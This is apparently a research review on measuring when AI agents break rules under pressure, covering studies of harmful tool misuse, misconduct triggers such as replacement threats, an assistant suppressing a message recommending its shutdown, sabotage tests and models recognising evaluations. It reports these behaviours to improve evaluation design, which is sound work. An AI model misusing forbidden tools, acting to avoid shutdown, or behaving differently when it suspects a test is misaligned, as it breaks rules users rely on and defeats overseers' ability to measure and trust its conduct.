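Sehwag and colleagues call the last column "resilience", but it includes only the runs in which the model used the harmful tool. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore looks less resilient than Gemini 2.0 Flash, although it never used the tool in 88% of scenarios, compared with 22% for Gemini. A better summary is the level by which half of all runs have ended in misuse. Gemini 2.0 Flash reaches this threshold within the tested range, but for o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o it lies somewhere beyond the strongest message.

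The totals also can't show that stronger messages have more effect, because a cumulative total can only rise as the run continues. An agent with a constant 5% chance of misuse at each of the 13 levels (counting the one before any message) would reach 49% by the end. The messages clearly matter, since more than 90% of GPT-4o's misuse came immediately after one. But each message also came after more failed attempts and a longer conversation than the one before. Sending the mildest message 12 times, or starting a new conversation at each level, would show how much of the effect depends on urgency.

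The safe tool was already failing in the first column, so even that column doesn't show how an agent behaves without pressure. Scenarios with a working safe tool would provide the missing catch trials. The levels are only ranks, because each message changes several things at once. Under time pressure, the deadline gets shorter while the stated losses grow and the sender becomes more senior, so a threshold at level 4 doesn't correspond to any number of hours.

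Ignorance of the rule doesn't explain most of the misuse. When the researchers asked whether the harmful tool was allowed, the models answered no in more than 99% of cases on average. Giving the tool a harmless-sounding name raised o4-mini's misuse from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the warning about its effects stayed the same. A threshold measured with a tool called "force_privilege_escalation" may therefore not hold for one called "enable_direct_access".

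### Varying many triggers independently

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 features of a scenario independently. Six were strategic features, which should matter to an agent pursuing a goal, such as a threat to replace the AI or a conflict between its goal and its users' wishes. The other six included instructions about how independently to act, the amount of irrelevant text and the date. The researchers collected 628,653 runs from 23 models in 11 environments. In one environment, an assistant that sorted a chief executive's messages could suppress a message that recommended shutting the assistant down.

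They fitted a logistic regression of the form

ln(odds of misconduct) = *b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂

where *b* is a baseline for each model and environment, and each *c* depends on the setting of one feature. The results are ratios of odds. Doubling the odds takes a misconduct rate from 1% to about 2%, from 33% to 50%, or from 96% to 98%. This puts rare and common behaviour on one scale, but it assumes that each feature has the same effect whatever the others are. A threat that mattered only when goals conflicted would violate that assumption.

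The largest effects came from giving the AI a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling it not to act against human wishes and telling it how independently to act. Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal shares of the behaviour. Whether the misconduct would achieve anything had little effect, which is some evidence that the models were not calculating its consequences. However, the models may have overlooked the consequences, because the scenarios often had several paragraphs on threats and conflicts and less on consequences.

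More capable models tended to respond more strongly to goal conflict. In the newest Claude models, much of that effect came from one environment, where misconduct meant failing to send an email the user had requested. The models often asked the user for clarification instead, which counted as misconduct even though a user might consider it sensible.

The first versions of these environments produced almost no misconduct, so the researchers revised them until some appeared. This process can make a feature look like a trigger when it has no effect. Suppose the payment developer writes 20 versions of a scenario that threatens to replace the assistant, and the assistant's true misconduct rate is 2% in all of them, with or without the threat. With 50 runs of each, there is about an 80% chance that at least one version shows a rate of 6% or more. If the developer keeps that version, removes the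 threat and runs it again, the rate will probably fall back towards 2%, and the threat will appear to have tripled the rate. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by testing revisions on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. The payment developer should also rerun the chosen version with the threat still in place.

Most of the strategic features had only two settings, so the study measures how strongly each one affects misconduct, but not how much of it an agent can face before misbehaving. Finding that threshold would require testing several levels of goal conflict.

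### When too little is also a fault

Item response theory usually assumes that more ability never lowers the chance of success. This assumption fails for many propensities, because success is most likely somewhere between too little and too much. For example, a payment assistant that is too reluctant to ask for confirmation will pay fraudulent invoices, while one that is too ready to ask will interrupt its user about every small purchase.

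Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore multiply a rising logistic curve by a falling one:

*P*(success) = *A* × σ[*a*(θ − *l*)] × σ[*a*(*u* − θ)]

Here σ is the logistic function, θ is the model's propensity, and *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task. The slope *a* is larger for narrow ranges, and *A* scales the curve so that it reaches 100% in the middle. If *u* is extremely large, the second curve has no effect and the formula becomes the usual one for ability.

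For example, a model might choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest average payoff, at $15. A very cautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one tries for the $500. If the question suits models with risk aversion between −3 and 1, a model at −1 is certain to succeed. With a basic slope of 1, the chance of success falls to about 54% at a risk aversion of 1 and 17% at 2.

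The researchers used system prompts to push 12 models towards or away from each of four propensities, in steps from −3 to +3. The propensities were risk aversion, extraversion, answering beyond one's knowledge, and preferring red to blue. Measured propensity usually followed the prompt closely, with correlations of at least 0.9 in most cases. But Nemotron's extraversion hardly moved (correlation 0.12), so researchers still need to measure a model's propensity rather than assume it matches the level set in the prompt.

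Using a model's propensities as well as its abilities improved predictions of its answers only slightly. The AUC for predicting correct answers rose by 0.019 on benchmarks left out of the fit and did not rise significantly on benchmarks included in it. GPT-4.1 chose the limits for each question by following a written rubric, so its errors could hide part of the benefit. None of the four propensities is a form of misconduct, but the formula could apply to misconduct too. For example, an agent that abandons its task whenever someone mentions a deadline will never break a rule to meet one, but it will also fail the task.

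### Checking a threshold against a known incentive

Two studies tested language models in games for which economic theory implies where a threshold should be. In the ultimatum game, one player offers to share 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. After a rejection, both normally get nothing, so a responder who only wants points should accept any offer, though people often reject low ones. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, added a version in which the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so a responder who only wants points should reject offers below 40 and accept those above it.

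In the original design, another copy of the same model made the offers, and seven of nine models never faced an offer between 30 and 40. Offers in that range were the ones that could show whether a model follows the payoffs or copies the human habit of rejecting offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf therefore gave 12 open models a fixed schedule of nine offers from 10 to 50, under both sets of payoffs.

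| Effect of the 40-point payment on the threshold | Models |
|---|---|
| Moved to where the payment put it | 1 |
| Moved part of the way | 2 |
| Moved in the wrong direction | 2 |
| Did not move | 3 |
| Appeared for the first time, but at 30 | 1 |
| No threshold under the new payoffs | 3 |

The only model that succeeded was R1-Distill, which was also the only one in the group trained in reasoning. It rejected offers from 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted those of 40 or more. A result from one model isn't enough to establish that reasoning training was the cause, especially as Bin Tareaf had switched off the optional reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when it could have had 40.

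An overall rejection rate would hide these differences. A responder that follows the payoffs rejects six of the nine offers, or 67%, but one that rejects two-thirds of offers at random has the same rate on average. Changing the payoffs also tests whether the threshold depends on them, which a single curve can't show. A threshold of 33 in one version looks like a response to incentives, but not if it stays at 33 when the payoffs change.

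Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, compared thresholds with a calculated point of indifference. An agent could keep a small reward for itself or pay to reveal a hazard facing its partner. In the test with scripted partners, paying always led to a team bonus, and the agent's gain from paying was

gain = α − 0.35 − *k*

where α is the agent's share of the bonus, 0.35 is the reward it gives up and *k* is the cost of the check. The gain is zero when α = 0.35 + *k*. With a cost of 0.10, an agent interested only in its own reward should switch at a share of 0.45.

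Malenfant varied the share at nine different costs to find the share at which each model paid half the time. These thresholds differed from the calculated boundary by an average of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5 paid more than half the time at every share, so they had no measurable threshold. Fable always identified the better-paid option correctly when asked, so a mistake in arithmetic does not explain its behaviour. It paid on 97.9% of the trials where paying reduced its own reward, and in some of its explanations it gave priority to protecting the partner.

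A small threshold error doesn't describe the whole curve either. Opus paid on 14.8% of trials when paying would have reduced its overall reward by 0.05, but on 46.3% of all trials where paying would have reduced its reward. It must have paid more often at some larger losses than at this small one, so its curve dips just below the boundary, and the threshold marks only the rise after the dip.

The payment developer can borrow both methods by using a penalty in dollars and then changing who bears it. If the assistant breaks the rule to spare its user a $1,000 penalty, the developer can test whether it still does so when the supplier has agreed to pay. A bargaining agent should follow its incentives, but the user may want the assistant to follow the payment rule at any penalty, in which case finding no threshold is a good result.

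### What clean runs leave open

A safe agent may never break the rule during a test, which leaves no curve to fit. If its true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could be as high as 1%. If the assistant faces such a situation a thousand times a day, a 1% rate would mean ten violations a day. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean runs.

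The bound is weaker if the runs repeat the same scenarios. If 30 scenarios are run ten times each and each scenario always produces the same response, the 300 runs count as only 30 trials, and the bound rises to nearly 10%. Imperfect scoring also weakens the bound. If a judge catches 80% of violations and raises no false alarms, the bound becomes 3/(0.8*n*), or 1.25% after 300 runs.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research at an AI company. A language model judge flagged a few runs, but staff who reviewed a sample of them found only false alarms. The researchers therefore had no confirmed examples of sabotage to use in measuring how much the judge missed. Their result is evidence against frequent, obvious sabotage in these scenarios, but it can't rule out rare or well-hidden cases.

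When everyday conditions produce few or no violations, a developer might apply strong pressure, fit a curve to the results and extend it down to everyday conditions. The estimate then depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose the assistant breaks the confirmation rule on 50% of trials with a $10,000 penalty and 16% with a $1,000 penalty. A logistic curve and a cumulative normal curve (the running total of a bell curve) can both pass through these points.

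| Penalty | Logistic | Cumulative normal |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 50% | 50% |
| $1,000 | 16% | 16% |
| $100 | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| $10 | 0.67% | 0.13% |
| $1 | 0.13% | 0.003% |

At $1, the two predictions differ by a factor of about 40. Testing at $10 would help only with many runs. Even if the logistic is correct, 300 runs at that penalty will contain no violations about 13% of the time. Both curves assume that the violation rate keeps falling towards zero. If the assistant misreads the rule once in 500 runs, its violation rate at $1 will be at least 0.2%, and we could not detect this from runs at large penalties, however many we did.

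### Can a model tell a test from real use?

All these rates come from tests, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Researchers can treat evaluation awareness, the ability to tell tests from real use, as a detection task in which a test is the signal. A hit is correctly identifying a test, and a false alarm is mistaking real use for a test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Twelve models read them and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to assess the model. The share of a model's answers that pointed to a test was taken as its evidence that the transcript was one. The AUC for telling tests from real use ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. If the evidence has equal variance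 for tests and real use, these correspond to d' values of about 1.0 and 1.7.

The questions may make a model more inclined to answer "test". If they raise the evidence equally for every transcript, the criterion shifts without changing the AUC, which is why Li and colleagues prefer the AUC to the raw share of "test" answers. That share averaged more than 0.83 on a group of benchmarks, but it was also about half in another of their experiments, which used two questions and real coding sessions. Because the questions and transcripts differed, the two figures can't be combined into a d', but they suggest a strong bias towards "test".

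Another problem is that the transcripts of real use came from several different models. Every judge rated sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote a session explained 11% of the variation in scores. If the tests come from one model and the real sessions from another, a judge can separate them by writing style without recognising a test. Having the judge rewrite up to the last nine messages did not remove the difference. Li and colleagues recommend using real sessions from the judge's own model family.

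The UK AI Security Institute's case study separates suspicion caused by the simulated surroundings from suspicion caused by the task. Souly and colleagues summarised the tasks from real sessions in which the institute's staff had used the coding assistant Claude Code, then reran them in a simulation where another model played the user and produced the tool-call results. The models being tested saw a real session and a simulated one, in random order, and chose which one was the test. Most did no better than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, which gives a d' of about 0.4. When the simulation contained the sabotage scenarios instead of ordinary tasks, every model they compared identified it more reliably.

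The simulation was therefore fairly convincing, and the high-stakes tasks were what made the model suspect a test. This matters less if real high-stakes tasks would make it equally suspicious, because it would then behave the same way in both. The institute can't easily check this, since models probably don't do such work often yet.

The researchers also counted how often models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 did this in 36.3% of cases and the Opus 4.5 preview in 17.1%. A developer would need the same counts from real sessions to tell whether Sonnet is better at spotting tests or just more inclined to say it is being tested.

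Models can also represent the difference between a test and real use without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt said the model was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each model, they averaged the differences in activations across the pairs to get a direction. At the best layer, this direction separated real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7 in every model. Choosing the best layer inflates the AUC, and the chats and benchmark questions also differ in topic and style. But the direction came from explicit statements about who the model was talking to, so topic alone is a less likely explanation.

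At least 93.9% of each model's answers to the benchmark questions showed no sign of awareness of being tested. The few signs that did appear barely correlated with the internal measure (below 0.19), and in four of the six models a random direction correlated with them at least as strongly. The absence of remarks about testing is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't detected a test.

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so a developer has to measure recognition and behaviour change separately. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% between their compliance when observed and when unobserved. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that awareness stated in a model's output had a limited effect on its behaviour.

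### When a stronger trigger looks more like a test

As the developer raises the penalty for paying an invoice late, the assistant has more reason to break the rule but also more reason to suspect a test, because a $10,000 penalty on a $1,500 invoice would look odd. The table shows what the developer would see if the assistant never broke the rule when it believed it was being tested.

| Penalty | Takes it for a test | Breaks the rule if it takes it as real | Observed violations |
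|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| $1,000 | 40% | 30% | 18% |
| $10,000 | 80% | 50% | 10% |

The observed rate of misconduct drops as the amount rises from $1,000 to $10,000, although the assistant's response to real pressure keeps rising. An assistant that takes every invoice as real and becomes more careful when the stakes are high could produce the same drop. Only the first assistant would be dangerous in real use. Suspicion can also increase misconduct, since a model may break rules more freely if it concludes that nothing in the scenario is real, so a rise in the rate is just as ambiguous.

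There is direct evidence that triggers affect whether models suspect a test. When Järviniemi and colleagues applied their regression to three Claude 4.5 models' remarks about being tested, they found that goal conflicts and threats raised the odds of a remark, at most about twofold. Human oversight and the misconduct's likely success affected the remarks about as much, though they had little effect on misconduct itself. The results were hard to predict, so a developer can't assume that only the most dramatic features make a model suspect a test.

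Discarding the runs in which the assistant mentions a test doesn't solve the problem. The work on internal representations suggests that the assistant often suspects a test without saying so. The remaining runs may also be the ones in which it read the invoice least carefully, which could itself change how often it breaks the rule.

### Designs that separate pressure from suspicion

The developer can vary the penalty and the signs of a test independently. At each penalty, half of the trials would contain obvious signs of a test, such as an invoice from "Example Company", and the other half would follow the format of the user's real invoices. If suspicion causes the fall at $10,000, the fall should shrink or disappear with the realistic invoices, whereas it should appear with both kinds of invoice if the assistant is being careful about high stakes. With 300 independent runs for each combination,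 a fall from 18% to 10% would be nearly three times its standard error. The developer also needs to confirm, in separate conversations, that the realistic invoices are harder to tell from real ones.

Realistic formatting won't help if the penalty is implausible. A better scenario would involve a setting where large losses are ordinary, such as a deposit that secures a contract worth from $100 to $10,000. The developer can then pair the scenarios at each level with real sessions, as Souly and colleagues did, and ask the assistant to identify which is the test. Levels are fair to compare if the assistant identifies the test equally well at each. If detection gets much easier at the top of the range, the developer should report the curve only up to that point.

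A matched trial can remove the pressure while keeping the scenario's appearance the same. For example, two emails could both mention a $10,000 penalty, but in one of them the supplier has already waived it. The emails look about equally like tests, so a difference in violations would come from the penalty. This comparison works well for explaining a rise in violations but is less useful for explaining a fall, because an assistant that suspects both emails are tests may break the rule in neither.

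With an open model, the developer can change the suspicion by steering the activations towards real use. If violations return at $10,000 and little changes at $100, suspicion was probably suppressing the violations at the larger amount. The steering direction might also represent something else, such as a general sense of danger, so the developer should also steer along random directions as a control and check that ordinary payments still go through. Heidari and colleagues found that steering towards a test made three models mention testing more, but steering towards real use did not consistently reduce these mentions, which were already rare. The developer would need another way to confirm that steering had lowered suspicion, such as asking the steered model which of two transcripts is a test.
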